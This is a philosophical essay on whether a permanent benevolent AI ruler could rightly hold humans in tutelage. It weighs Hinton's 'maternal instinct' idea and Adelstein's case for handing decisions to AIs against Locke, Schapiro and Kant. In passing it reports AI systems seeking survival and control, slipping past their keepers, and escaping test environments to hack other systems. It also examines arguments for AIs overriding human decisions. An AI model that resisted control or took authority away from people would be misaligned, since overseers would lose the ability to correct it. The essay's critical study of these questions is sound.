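# Permanent tutelage under a benevolent AI and the developmental value of self-government

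## A benevolent AI ruler compared to a parent

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that, once AI systems far surpass people at intellectual work, humanity will do best if such a system looks after it as a parent looks after a child, or makes its most serious decisions. Critics reply that people who never govern themselves lose something important, however kindly and competently someone else governs them. This objection is much older than AI. Immanuel Kant used the word "immaturity" for the inability to use one's own understanding without another's direction, and John Stuart Mill asked what sort of human beings a good despot would produce.

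The comparison with a parent is widely discussed today because of Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he proposed that developers build "maternal instincts" into superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Egan reported his reasoning for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He thinks the companies' plan to keep such systems submissive will fail because the systems will be so much smarter than their keepers that they will get around them as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He therefore looked for cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and found only a baby controlling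 its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, while admitting that he did not know how engineers would build in such instincts.

He has kept returning to the idea. Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026) reports that he said in August 2026 that people might still manage to make AI care about them more than about itself "because we're still in control". That October, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he told a festival audience in Tenerife why an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its maternal instinct. A mother may want to sleep while her baby cries, he said, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer.

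In Hinton's comparison, the weaker party controls the stronger one, whereas a parent is usually pictured as ruling the child, deciding when it goes to bed and which school it attends. Hinton's baby gives no orders, but its crying moves the mother to act. The baby's control is limited, though. Its crying signals that something is wrong, but the mother works out what it is and chooses the remedy, and the baby can neither overrule nor replace her. An AI with the same disposition could run every public institution on Earth and still count as controlled by humans in Hinton's sense, as long as human distress reliably moved it to act.

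Several of Hinton's later remarks suggest a parent who rules. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that humans would not be the masters of such systems, and that only other AI mothers could control a rogue one. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles held by privileged men*, quotes him as preferring mothers to assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* quotes one of his Toronto slides, in which the AI wants people to realize their "full but rather limited potential". An all-powerful carer whom nobody can dismiss, and who has a settled view of how far the people in her care can develop, is close to a ruler. Hinton is trying to keep people alive, though, and it would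 be unfair to read a theory of government into a few conference talks.

Two other AI researchers responded to the 2025 talk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the proposal a simplified version of his own, in which engineers hard-wire goals and guardrails into a system. His guardrails include both empathy and subservience to humans, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*. A mother has empathy for her child but is not subservient to it, and the two guardrails conflict whenever people order something that will hurt them. Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that he had framed the matter wrongly. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and she said that no human being should choose to give up their dignity. LeCun was discussing how to build a safe system, while Li's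 objection would apply even if Hinton's system worked exactly as he hopes.

### The argument that AI should decide

Hinton wants an AI mother because he fears that the alternative is extinction, while other writers want AI to make public decisions because they expect its decisions to be better. In *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, Bartlett (2016) started from human limits. He noted that few people can hold more than nine unrelated items in mind at once, and asked how such beings could understand and manage a world of some 196 countries. He also listed psychological handicaps such as vested interests, poor control of emotion and a love of politics as a contest. Bartlett assumed, without arguing for it, that humans have a dismal record of governing themselves. His point about memory is also weak on its own, since people can use a computer's memory without letting the computer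 govern.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) makes the fullest recent case for giving AIs this role. Its author, Matthew Adelstein, is a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He argues on three grounds for "handoff", in which humanity gives most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about ethics and revise their values as they learn.

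One ground is virtue. Evolution shaped human character without moral aims, whereas developers can build AIs with moral aims in mind, so he sees no comparable limit on how compassionate or scrupulous an AI could become. He already suspects he would prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents, although he grants that Claude is not yet coherent enough for the office. Another ground is intellectual competence. A world with superintelligence will face problems such as dividing up the resources of space without wasting them in competition, or stopping small groups from using new technology to threaten a whole civilisation. The last is speed, because some threats may require decisions faster than any human can make them.

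His argument depends heavily on how poor he expects the alternative to be. He compares a world that someone has optimised according to the right values, a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral views, and an "unguided" world like the present one, which he expects if humans keep control. He guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, so a human-run future would achieve under 1 per cent of the possible value. He supports the low figure partly by arguing that nearly every past society committed moral crimes it considered normal, and that it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. He suggests that our errors may include neglecting the suffering of wild animals and, in future, neglecting digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). The figures are guesses,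 as he says, and he leaves part of their defence to later essays. They matter a great deal because they make the loss of a human say seem minor. Someone who thought that a human-run future would capture half of the possible value would find the two options much closer.

Adelstein argues against having the AI advise while people make the decisions. He compares this to giving a rank amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which nobody would expect to improve Carlsen's play. If the AI judges better, then in most cases where the two disagree, the human is wrong. He adds that people tend to accept moral changes that require little sacrifice, so an advisory AI would fail to correct the errors they are most attached to. This is probably his best argument against a merely advisory AI, and it does not depend on the guesses about cosmic value. But in chess everyone agrees on what counts as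 winning, and the argument assumes that the questions put to the AI also have a correct answer, or at least one that people would accept after long reflection.

He also responds to the complaint that handoff would disenfranchise humanity. He argues that most future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands would exclude far more beings than it would include. Giving digital minds political rights could bring about handoff anyway, because they would outnumber human voters. He further suggests a bargain in which people keep control of the solar system while AIs direct the use of everything beyond it. He also finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only as a means to good decisions, and points out that societies deny children the vote with few objections. This example returns to the comparison with a parent, this time one who rules, and an obvious objection is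 that children who lack a vote today will get one later.

Adelstein sets six conditions for handoff, which he does not want soon. There must be strong evidence that the AIs are aligned, meaning that they have no hidden aims at odds with what their makers intended. That evidence could come from good behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or from research that infers a model's motives from its internal workings. The AIs must show philosophical aptitude, which surveys of professional philosophers might help establish. They must be willing to keep revising their values rather than lock in the ones they start with. Their preferences must be coherent over time, unlike those of current models. They must be intelligent enough for whatever people entrust to them, and only "immense cognitive superiority" would justify handing over most decisions. Finally, they need a track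 record, first in lower-stakes work such as running a company and then through a period in which humans make the large decisions in consultation with them.

If handoff comes early, he would also like a legal way for humans to take power back, something like a constitutional convention. He discussed the essay on Forethought's podcast, including whether handoff should stay reversible or whether humanity should "tie ourselves to the mast".

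### A ruler without the usual faults

A benevolent AI ruler here means a hypothetical AI that holds final authority over public decisions, aims at human good, and decides better than humans do. Its aims do not drift, no faction captures it, and humans cannot remove it. It leaves private life largely free. People choose their work, partners, faith, friends and home towns, and they can run a bakery or a choir as they please. But they cannot settle the law, taxes, or matters of war and peace.

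Nobody knows how to build a benevolent AI ruler, so assuming one is generous. Boran cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human maternal instincts depend on a chemistry and physiology that computers lack. According to Egan, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. The assumption is still useful because it lets us ask whether there is anything wrong with being ruled well. Examples of cruelty and blunders can't answer that question, since everyone agrees that a cruel or blundering ruler would be bad.

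The case also goes further than Adelstein does. He would keep an early handoff reversible, and his bargain over the solar system would leave people governing themselves at home. A ruler with authority over Earth whom nobody can remove is closer to the mother in Hinton's analogy, whom nobody can fire. Objections to such a ruler therefore do not necessarily apply to Adelstein's milder arrangements.

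Suppose the sea will flood a coastal city within fifty years. If the AI only advises, it may recommend moving inland, but the inhabitants can vote to build a wall instead, and their decision stands. If the wall fails, they will have made the mistake themselves. If the AI rules temporarily, it orders the move, but its authority returns to the inhabitants on some date or under some condition (called handback), and they decide about the next flood. A permanent benevolent AI ruler orders the move and also decides about every later flood. It listens to the inhabitants and weighs their grief at leaving, perhaps more carefully than any parliament would, and it may even change the plan because of it. The inhabitants therefore have the kind of influence that the baby has over its mother in Hinton's comparison.

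Tutelage is the old legal word for the condition of people under a benevolent AI ruler. A guardian decides the affairs of a person in tutelage, called the ward, for the ward's own good, as a court-appointed guardian does for an orphan. A ward may be happy and well off, and a good guardian listens to the ward, but the guardian makes the decisions. In permanent tutelage, the ward never takes over. The opposite condition for a whole people is self-government, in which the people make the decisions that bind them and can change those decisions.

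Adelstein observes that representative democracy is already a kind of handoff, since voters leave most decisions to the people they elect. But voters still govern themselves, because they can replace those people at the next election and have the new ones repeal their predecessors' laws. If they elected an AI and kept the power to dismiss it, they would not be its wards. They would become wards if they lost that power, even if they had voted to give it up.

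A child in time becomes as capable as its parents, but people ruled by a benevolent superintelligence might learn a great deal and still fall further behind it each year. If the AI's authority rests on being the better judge, that authority would then never end. Perhaps, though, this kind of authority should end once the ward can decide well enough, even if the guardian is still better at it.

The other question is whether permanent tutelage would harm people even if it left them as healthy, safe, rich and happy as they would have been under their own government. If participation matters only because of the decisions it produces, as Adelstein is inclined to think, then tutelage under a better decision-maker would not harm them. Li's appeal to dignity and agency suggests that it would, but she has not said exactly what the inhabitants of the relocated city would be missing.

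## When a parent's authority is justified, and why it ends

Parents decide many things for their children without asking permission, and hardly anyone objects. If a benevolent AI ruler stood to humanity as a parent stands to a child, it might have the same right to decide, depending on where parents get their authority. That question mattered in seventeenth-century England because royalists used fatherhood to defend absolute monarchy. Sir Robert Filmer, whose *Patriarcha* was published in 1680, argued that God gave Adam absolute power over his descendants and that kings inherit this fatherly power from Adam. On this view, subjects owe their king a child's obedience for their whole lives.

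### Locke's answer to Filmer

John Locke wrote *Two Treatises of Government* against Filmer, but in the chapter *Of Paternal Power* he agreed that parents rule their children. In his view, adults are free because they have reason, which lets them know the law they live under and keep within it. A small child doesn't have reason yet, so whoever understands for the child must also decide for the child. Parents have a duty to do this, and their power comes from that duty.

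The power therefore has limits. A father may discipline his son, but he has no claim on the son's life or on anything the son earns. If he abandons the child, his power passes to the foster-father who takes the child in. This helps the case for an AI guardian, because if authority rests on care, the guardian wouldn't need to be a parent. The power is also temporary. Locke compared it to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and finally drop off. English law ended it at 21. By then the son needs only to have reached the state of reason that once made his father free, even if he is not yet as wise as his father.

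Locke's best argument against Filmer imagines an infant king. Suppose Adam's true heir took the throne with all the power Filmer describes, then died just after his own son was born. The baby would be an absolute monarch, but his mother, nurse and tutors would still have to tell him what to do. Their authority would not make him any less a king, and it would prepare him to rule. Locke wrote that if anybody asked when his own son would be old enough to be free, he would answer that it would be when the king was old enough to govern. A person needs the same ordinary maturity to run his own life as a king needs to rule a country.

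He also argued that mothers share parental power equally, which makes it a poor model for the rule of one man. Nor can a king's power be fatherly power, because the king would then hold all of it, yet any subject with children has as much power over them as the king has over his.

An AI ruler's claim to authority would rest on better judgement rather than descent from Adam. Locke accepted that merit places some people above others, and that a man may owe a benefactor more than he could ever repay. But he denied that wisdom or kindness gives anyone a right to make laws for other people. For example, a king must honour his mother all his life, but he is not her subject. By the same reasoning, people whom an AI had saved from a plague might owe it boundless gratitude without owing it obedience.

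Locke mostly asserts this, though, as part of the natural equality he assumes from the start, and he never had to consider a ruler far wiser than everyone else. He also wrote in the same chapter that a law hardly deserves the name of confinement if it only hedges people in "from bogs and precipices". Supporters of AI rule could argue that all of a benevolent AI's laws are hedges of this kind.

They could also use Locke's account of the first kings. Locke thought grown children often left their father in charge because they had always brought him their quarrels, he loved them all, and they had no wish to escape his care. A people might come under an AI's rule in a similar way, by asking for its advice until they stopped arguing with it. But Locke insisted that a father ruled his grown children only by their consent, not by right of fatherhood. His rule also lasted only while they remained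 in the family, and nobody could leave the rule of an AI that governed the whole Earth.

### Bad choices and choices that are not yet one's own

When Locke says that children lack reason, he could mean that they choose badly or that they can't yet make choices that are truly their own. The difference matters a great deal for an AI ruler, and the philosopher Tamar Schapiro has done the most to clarify it.

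Schapiro (1999), in *What Is a Child?*, asked what could make it right to treat a person as if her life were not quite her own to lead. According to PLATO's *What is a child*, a summary by an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, she compares childhood to Kant's state of nature, where people cannot settle who rightfully owns what because they have no common authority yet. A child has plenty of impulses, but no settled self with the authority to choose among them. She must therefore decide what kind of agent to become before she has the capacities to decide it. According to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Schapiro's solution is play, in which children act the part of an agent until they become one.

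In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Schapiro considered the more common defence of parental authority, that children make bad choices. She argued that this defence fails for anyone strongly opposed to paternalism among adults, because adults also make bad choices and nobody takes over their lives. An injured adult may refuse life-saving treatment, and an adult who can't read may turn down lessons, but a child has to go to school. Howard Cohen, who argued for equal rights for children, had drawn the radical conclusion that if the only trouble is that children choose badly, they should have advisers, as adults have lawyers and accountants, and decide for themselves whether to follow the advice.

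In Schapiro's example, a father lets his two-year-old daughter pick her pyjamas but steps in if she picks a pair too thin for a winter night. If he forced his wife to change hers, she would complain that he was treating her like a child, and she would be right even if she was going to be cold. On Schapiro's account, the wife's decision is her own, while the daughter's is still a proposal that an adult must approve before it takes effect. The inhabitants of the flooded city are in the daughter's position under a permanent AI ruler.

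An AI that chose better than everyone would have a claim to authority over everyone if bad choices alone justified authority. But if authority is justified only over people whose choices are not yet their own, the AI has no claim over ordinary adults, however foolish they are.

Schapiro argues that children's choices are not really their own, but this is hard to believe of every choice a twelve-year-old makes. And when parents decide whether a teenager may drive, they consider whether he is likely to crash, not whether the crash would be truly his own. Schapiro replies that her argument is meant to explain why adults have authority over children in the first place. How adults should use that authority is a separate question, and there they should consider the likelihood of a crash. This reply seems fair, but her argument still depends heavily on a line between adults and children that real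 children cross gradually.

She also asks why adults should fill the gap. A child is under alien rule whether it is ruled by its parents or by its instincts, so adults have to earn their authority by governing the child better than instinct would. This includes protecting it from harm and helping it learn to govern itself, since the child has an interest in becoming a free person. Parents who look after a son beautifully but keep him infantile have failed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood* reports widespread agreement that adults must nurture a child's capacity to become autonomous, although philosophers disagree about when children first have any autonomy and whether childhood is a bad condition to be in.

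### Three conditions for tutelage

Locke and Schapiro together suggest three conditions that a guardian must meet:

- The ward is incapable of managing the affairs in question.
- The guardian works to end the incapacity.
- The guardian's authority stops when the incapacity ends.

A parent's authority must end once the child becomes capable. A permanent AI ruler never gives up its authority, so it can meet this condition only if people never become capable of governing themselves.

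Under permanent tutelage, the AI decides whether to help people become capable of governing themselves. It might run superb schools and explain every decision in language that people could follow, or it might conclude that they are happier not bothering with politics. Even the first approach would be odd, because parents teach a daughter about money so that she can manage her own, whereas the AI might teach everyone public finance and never let them set a budget.

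The remaining justification is incapacity, and nearly everything depends on it. Kant thought a government that treats its subjects as immature children was the greatest despotism imaginable, and colonial powers claimed to rule whole peoples until they were ready to rule themselves. Neither example establishes what readiness consists of, including whether wards must be as capable as their guardian or just capable enough to govern themselves.

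### Good enough, or as good as the guardian

Suppose that governing a country reasonably well takes an ability of 60, and that a child has 30, an ordinary adult has 70 and the AI has 1,000. Under a threshold rule, people may govern themselves once they reach 60, while under a comparison rule, whoever has more ability decides for whoever has less.

| Who might rule whom | Threshold rule (60) | Comparison rule |
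|---|---|---|
| A parent (70) and a child (30) | The parent decides | The parent decides |
| The same parent (70) and the child, now grown (65) | The child decides for herself | The parent decides |
| A clever neighbour (75) and an adult (70) | The adult decides for himself | The neighbour decides |
| The AI (1,000) and an adult (70) | The adult decides for himself | The AI decides |

Both rules give the parent authority over the young child, which is probably why people rarely notice that they differ. Their results differ once she grows up. The comparison rule keeps a capable woman under her father because he is slightly better at running things, and it puts him under his neighbour. It would even put the AI under another AI with an ability of 1,001. Locke's account is a threshold rule, since the son becomes free when he reaches the state that made his father free.

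Supporters of AI rule can reply that only a huge difference in ability gives anyone authority. Adelstein's demand for immense cognitive superiority is a condition of this sort. Suppose that "huge" means ten times the ability. That rules out the neighbour but not the AI. It also rules out the parent, whose ability of 70 is little more than twice the child's 30. A huge gap in ability therefore can't be what gives parents their authority. It might still be a good reason to let an AI rule, but supporters would have to defend it without the comparison to a parent.

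Permanent tutelage does have a defence. If an adult at 70 governs acceptably and the AI governs brilliantly, the difference across billions of people could be a very large number of lives. The woman in Schapiro's example will only be cold in her own bed, but a citizen who votes for a bad sea wall may drown the people next door. A right to make mistakes with one's own life doesn't automatically cover mistakes with other people's. Adelstein similarly argues that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say before researchers decide which treatments to develop.

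This is a serious objection to relying on Schapiro alone. But the cancer researchers work under laws and budgets that voters can change, so the example supports delegating work to experts, which everyone already accepts. The votes of badly informed citizens have always affected well-informed ones, yet few people conclude that the better-informed half of a country may take the vote from the other half, even if it would use the power kindly. With a demand of 60, the comparison with a parent therefore favours self-rule. People would make worse decisions under it, and someone who cares only about results will reject it for that reason.

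### Children without a vote

Adelstein's remark that few people object to denying children the vote seems to avoid this. If it is acceptable to exclude children because they would vote badly, and adults would decide badly by a superintelligence's standards, then excluding adults should be acceptable too.

The usual reply is that a child will grow up. Someone who gets the vote at 18 and lives to 80 has it for 62 years, and the same rule applies to everyone. People under a permanent AI ruler would never get to govern themselves. We can expect children to grow up because billions have done so, but we have no such evidence that adults could catch up with a superintelligence.

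I don't think this reply is enough by itself, however.

A ten-year-old with a fatal illness will never vote, but hardly anyone thinks she should therefore get a ballot now. The main reason for excluding her must be that a ten-year-old can't yet do what voting requires. So the exclusion of children supports excluding adults only if adults also fall below the threshold of competence.

Existing voting laws don't rank people by ability. They deny the vote to a well-read fifteen-year-old and give it to a fifty-year-old who has never followed the news. Adelstein is right that most voters know little about what they are voting on, but democracies don't test them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think societies should protect children from disastrous decisions even when their capacities are like those of adults. If the reason is the child's stage of life, it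 gives an AI even less of a claim to authority over adults.

Adults under full guardianship would be a better example for Adelstein. Many countries have taken away their right to vote, and some of these adults will never recover the abilities they lack.

### When the job becomes too hard for everyone

If the demand rises from 60 to 200 and everyone's ability stays the same, the child at 30 and the adult at 70 both fall short, and only the AI at 1,000 is good enough. The threshold rule, which protected adults from guardianship when the demand was 60, now puts them all under a guardian. This is the strongest case for the AI based on the comparison with a parent, because it assumes only that nobody should do a job they can't do, not that superior beings may rule inferior ones.

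The demands on humans could well rise. Adelstein expects some threats to move too fast for humans, and he expects managing AIs to get harder as they become more complex. The philosopher Daniel Wikler, quoted in Hanson's *Future Incompetence* (2009), describes how people can become incapable without losing any ability. He observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may not seem slow to themselves on certain farms, but may as soon as they move to the city. Superintelligence might put all humans in the same position by making the world more demanding.

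Wikler has applied this thought to a future in which most people have enhanced their minds. If the majority today may restrict the liberties of people it judges incompetent, for their own good, then an enhanced majority could do the same to those who remained unenhanced. *Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future* (2023) draws on classical liberalism to defend the liberties of people with normal minds against this argument. A liberal can resist Wikler by tying those liberties to a fixed level of competence, but will find it much harder if the competence required depends on whatever the world happens to demand.

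Medical ethicists have a related dispute about whether patients must show more competence to make riskier decisions. Roberts (2018) argues that they must, and that people who show competence gain a right to be left alone. DeMarco (2002), in *Competence and Paternalism*, rejects this kind of sliding scale. On Roberts's view, a patient could be competent to refuse a painkiller but not a heart operation. If the same held for nations, each dangerous new technology would raise the standard a nation had to meet, until no nation met it.

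In *The Child in the Moral Order* (1977), Francis Schrag pointed out that even the fiercest opponents of paternalism accept it for children, and that they rely heavily on a distinction between children and adults that they haven't examined. He looked for an ability that clearly separates the two at around the age of majority and found none. Rationality in the ordinary sense grows gradually, and many adults would fail precise tests of logical thinking. He could therefore imagine a more complicated world in which most adults were like today's children, and far-sighted people restrained them for their own good. He still wanted a firm line between childhood and adulthood, because he thought anyone who acted as a parent to other adults would almost certainly end up exploiting them. This reason no longer applies if we assume that an AI ruler is benevolent and so wouldn't exploit the people it governs.

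Schapiro's reason for ending parental authority still applies however hard the world becomes, because adults' choices remain their own. But a person isn't always entitled to act on a choice just because it is their own. A man with no training may not fly an airliner full of passengers, even though the decision to try would be his.

The airliner also suggests a limit to the case for AI rule. Passengers let the pilot fly the plane, but they choose where to go. Public decisions likewise don't all become too hard for people at once. Stopping an engineered virus may demand 200 while setting school hours still demands 60. In the flooded city, predicting the sea level in fifty years might be beyond any human, but deciding how much risk to accept in order to stay near the family graves doesn't take that expertise. An AI with authority over only the tasks that people can't do would have far less power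 than a benevolent AI ruler. Its supporters could answer that the tasks are entangled, because school hours affect how a virus spreads. They sometimes are, but that is a reason to let the AI close schools in an epidemic and hardly a reason to give it permanent control of school hours.

### Adults who stay under guardianship

Some people never become able to manage their own affairs, and others lose the ability for good. Locke said that people who never reach the use of reason remain under the government of others for as long as they lack it, and the law has long provided guardians for such people. A woman with advanced dementia may need someone to run her finances until she dies, and her guardian does nothing wrong by failing to cure her. So permanent tutelage can be right, and the duty to end an incapacity requires ending it only as far as anyone can. If all of humanity were as permanently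 unable to manage its public affairs as this woman is to manage her finances, a permanent AI guardian could meet all three conditions.

Guardianship law has become more careful about judging competence. Courts traditionally treated competence as all or nothing, so someone who couldn't manage an inheritance might also lose the right to decide where to live. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, whose title uses a now-dated term, defended newer laws that limit a guardian to the matters a person can't handle, arguing that these laws give people more freedom while keeping the protection they need.

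The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, went further. Under Article 12, states must recognise that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and must give them access to the support they need to use it. The treaty encouraged a move from substituted decision-making, in which a guardian decides, usually according to the guardian's view of the person's best interests, to supported decision-making, in which the person decides with help. A friend might explain a lease in simple words, or interpret gestures that a stranger wouldn't understand, but the person who will live there decides whether to sign it.

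How far states must go is in dispute. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention said that they must replace substituted decision-making altogether. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on a judgement of best interests. It objected to tests of mental capacity partly because states apply them to disabled people but let everyone else make foolish decisions untested. Canada and Australia had already declared that they understood the convention to allow substituted decisions in some circumstances. Critics of the committee point to people in comas or severe psychosis. They argue that somebody else has to decide for a man in a coma, and that calling the decision-maker a supporter only makes the power harder to see and to check. The critics seem right about the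 coma, but the committee's complaint about a double standard is still a good one for the many people who can express a preference.

Neither side gives much support to permanent rule by an AI. Even those who defend guardianship generally want it to be a last resort, limited in scope and open to review. Article 12 itself calls for safeguards, including regular review by an independent body. Review can show that a ward has recovered or that a less drastic arrangement would now do. It would therefore still serve a purpose under a benevolent AI ruler, even though a supporter may object that courts review guardians because guardians steal and make mistakes, which such a ruler by assumption doesn't.

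The less drastic arrangement is an AI that supports people's decisions. If its advice raised an adult from 70 to 210, the adult would pass a threshold of 200 while remaining far below the AI's 1,000. Adelstein's comparison with an amateur who can veto Magnus Carlsen's moves doesn't address this point, because it compares the pair with Carlsen rather than with a standard for playing well enough. He also notes that teams of humans and chess engines could for a time beat stronger engines, though he doesn't expect such partnerships to remain the best arrangement.

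He has two better replies. One is that people tend to ignore advice that asks for real sacrifices, so the figure of 210 would describe what people could do, not what they do. The tenant may likewise listen to his friend and sign a bad lease anyway. Supported decision-making accepts that risk, but the tenant risks mainly his own money, while a country can ruin its neighbours.

The other reply is that explanation doesn't help when somebody has to decide within seconds. People can prepare for some of these cases, as patients do when they write down which treatments they would refuse if they lost consciousness. A parliament could authorise an AI to shut off any power station under cyberattack. The parliament could then review each shutdown and rewrite the instruction the following year. In an emergency nobody had imagined, the AI would need broad authority to act on its own judgement, but only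 until people had time to decide what to do next.

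## Kant on self-incurred immaturity

In *An Answer to the Question*, better known as "What Is Enlightenment?", Kant defined enlightenment as leaving an immaturity that is one's own fault. He wrote the essay in September 1784 for a Berlin monthly that had raised the question in an earlier issue. Children and patients with dementia are not to blame for being unable to manage their own affairs, but Kant argued that most adults who live under guardians have no such excuse.

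The German word for immaturity, *Unmündigkeit*, came from the law. According to Kant's translator James Schmidt, it applied to children and to women of any age, whom a guardian or proxy had to represent in court. Kant extended it to anyone who needs another person's direction in order to think, and he called the condition "self-incurred" when it comes from a lack of resolve and courage rather than a lack of understanding. He therefore took Horace's "dare to be wise" as his motto.

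Like Locke, Kant thought that nature frees people from other people's direction when they grow up. Many still gladly stay immature, which Kant blamed on laziness and cowardice. Lazy people, he argued, don't need to think as long as they can pay for a book that understands things for them, a pastor who has a conscience for them and a doctor who chooses their diet.

Kant argued that the guardians encourage cowardice. They make their "domesticated animals" stupid and keep them in a walking cart, a small bottomless carriage on casters that let toddlers move around without falling. The guardians then warn their charges that walking alone is dangerous. Kant thought the danger was not very great, since people would learn to walk after a few falls, but one fall usually frightens them out of trying again.

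Kant's remark that people learn to walk after a few falls is probably the weakest part of the essay when we apply it to AI. He was thinking mainly of religion, where a person who reasons badly can reconsider, but a country that mishandles an engineered virus may not get a second attempt. The remark still applies to the many public decisions that people can get wrong and then correct, such as school hours or tram routes.

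Kant also thought that long dependence leaves people really unable to think for themselves. A man who has always been guided by others grows fond of his dependence and cannot yet use his own understanding, because nobody ever let him try. Kant compares him to someone just freed from fetters, who would be unsure of jumping even the narrowest ditch. Few people therefore escape by their own efforts. Kant had more hope for a whole public, because a few independent thinkers will always turn up, even among the guardians, and will encourage others to think for themselves if the state leaves them free. He thought a revolution might bring down a despot, but that the unthinking masses would then follow new prejudices just as they had followed the old ones.

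Kant thought the most important freedom for enlightenment was the freedom to make public use of one's reason, which means writing as a scholar for the whole reading world. A person makes private use of reason when acting in a post or office. The terms are confusing, since a pastor makes private use of his reason when he preaches to a full church and public use of it when he writes an article alone at home. An officer on duty must obey an order, but he may later publish an essay on the army's mistakes. A citizen must pay a tax but may write that it is unjust. Kant thought the state could restrict private use quite tightly without much harm to enlightenment, but must leave public use free.

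### Three ways of depending on an AI

Suppose a retired accountant could work out which of two pension reforms he prefers, but he asks an AI and votes as it recommends because he would rather watch football. His immaturity is self-incurred in Kant's sense. Schulting, in *Maturity, Freedom of Thought and Emancipation*, calls Kant's explanation an argument from comfort, and adds that people who accept an expert's absolute authority also hand the expert all the responsibility. An AI makes such deference more tempting than it was in 1784, because it can replace all three of Kant's examples, the book, the pastor and the doctor.

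But if the AI judges pensions better than the accountant, following its advice may not be lazy. Kant's guardians offer little reason to trust them besides their confidence. An AI with an excellent record offers a better reason, and a sensible person might follow its advice after thinking hard about whom to trust.

Schulting answers that Kant never asked people to do without experts, and that what matters is who has the final authority over what a person accepts as true. He quotes a test from Kant's 1786 essay "What Does It Mean to Orient Oneself in Thinking?" Before accepting something, a person should ask whether they could make their reason for accepting it into a universal principle for the use of reason. Kant thought anyone could apply this test, even someone who knows very little about the subject.

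Suppose the accountant accepts the AI's forecast because its forecasts have been right for twenty years and independent auditors check its figures. He could reasonably want everyone to trust sources for that reason. His neighbour accepts the same forecast because the AI made it, and would have accepted the opposite just as readily. The two men vote the same way, but the accountant is relying on the AI as an expert, and can notice if its record gets worse and stop relying on it. The neighbour can't do without direction, so he has to wait for someone to tell him.

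Under a permanent AI ruler, however, the accountant's care does not affect who governs. Even if he concludes that the AI no longer deserves his trust, it still sets his pension, so he remains a ward although he is mature in Kant's sense.

A parliament might face a question that no human can understand, even with the AI's simplest explanation, such as whether a proposed defence against an engineered virus will work. The members' dependence on the AI would not be self-incurred in Kant's sense, because they lack understanding and courage can't supply it. This is the best part of the essay for supporters of AI rule, who can argue that Kant wanted people to use the understanding they have and never told them to pretend to more.

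Kant would probably have asked who decided that a question was beyond people, since the guardians he describes say the same about walking. People often discover what they can understand only by trying, which they couldn't do if an AI kept hard questions from them. Kant also didn't think that hard questions should automatically go to the ruler. War is among the hardest public questions, yet he wanted the people's representatives to approve each declaration of war, as Taylor points out in *Democratic Transitions and the Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Political Thought* (2006).

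Suppose that a woman's grandparents voted for permanent AI rule. She has never seen a public decision that any human could change, and she can't judge a budget because nobody has ever needed her to. Nobody has let her try to govern herself, so it is hard to see how her immaturity could be self-incurred.

Freyenhagen (2026), in *Enlightening*, finds this tension throughout the essay. Kant begins by blaming the immature for their laziness and cowardice, but within a paragraph he describes guardians who frighten and confine them. Because he defines enlightenment as emergence from "self-incurred" immaturity, it is unclear whether someone who escapes immaturity imposed by others has become enlightened.

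Johann Georg Hamann, a friend of Kant's, objected to the essay almost immediately, in a letter to Christian Jacob Kraus dated 18 December 1784. According to First Things' *Hamann, Kant, Enlightenment*, he blamed the ward's immaturity on "the blindness of his guardian who pretends to see", not on the ward's laziness. He therefore reversed Kant's definition, describing true enlightenment as an exit from a self-incurred guardianship.

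Schulting defends Kant by arguing that a person is responsible for getting out of her immaturity, if that is at all possible, even if other people caused it, because nobody else can free her without becoming a new guardian. This is a good point about people who have some room to act, but the woman born under the AI has hardly any, and Hamann seems right about her. If the AI's rule left her incapable, its supporters can't use her incapacity to justify that rule.

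Supporters of AI rule can still draw on Hamann. He condemned guardians who only pretend to see, and a benevolent AI ruler is assumed to see very well. Nor did he think dependence was shameful. Green (1999), in *Hamann's letter to Kraus*, translates a passage in which Hamann gladly accepts Plato as a guardian of his understanding, with a grain of salt and without guilt. He thought maturity lay in recognising one's dependence on God. But Hamann chose Plato and could stop reading him whenever he liked. According to First Things, he also believed that each person should be both guardian and dependent, whereas people under a benevolent AI ruler would only ever be dependents.

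### Why no generation may appoint permanent guardians

A country could pass from the accountant's dependence to the granddaughter's in about fifty years. The first generation gives up its say because doing so is comfortable, and later generations never have one. Kant discusses a similar decision in the middle of his essay, using a church as his example.

In the months before Kant wrote, Germans had been arguing about whether Lutheran clergy should have to swear loyalty to their church's creed. Kant asked whether a synod could swear to a creed that nobody may ever alter, and so secure a permanent guardianship over its members and, through them, over the people. He answered that such a contract would be void even if the highest power in the state, its parliaments and the most solemn peace treaties confirmed it.

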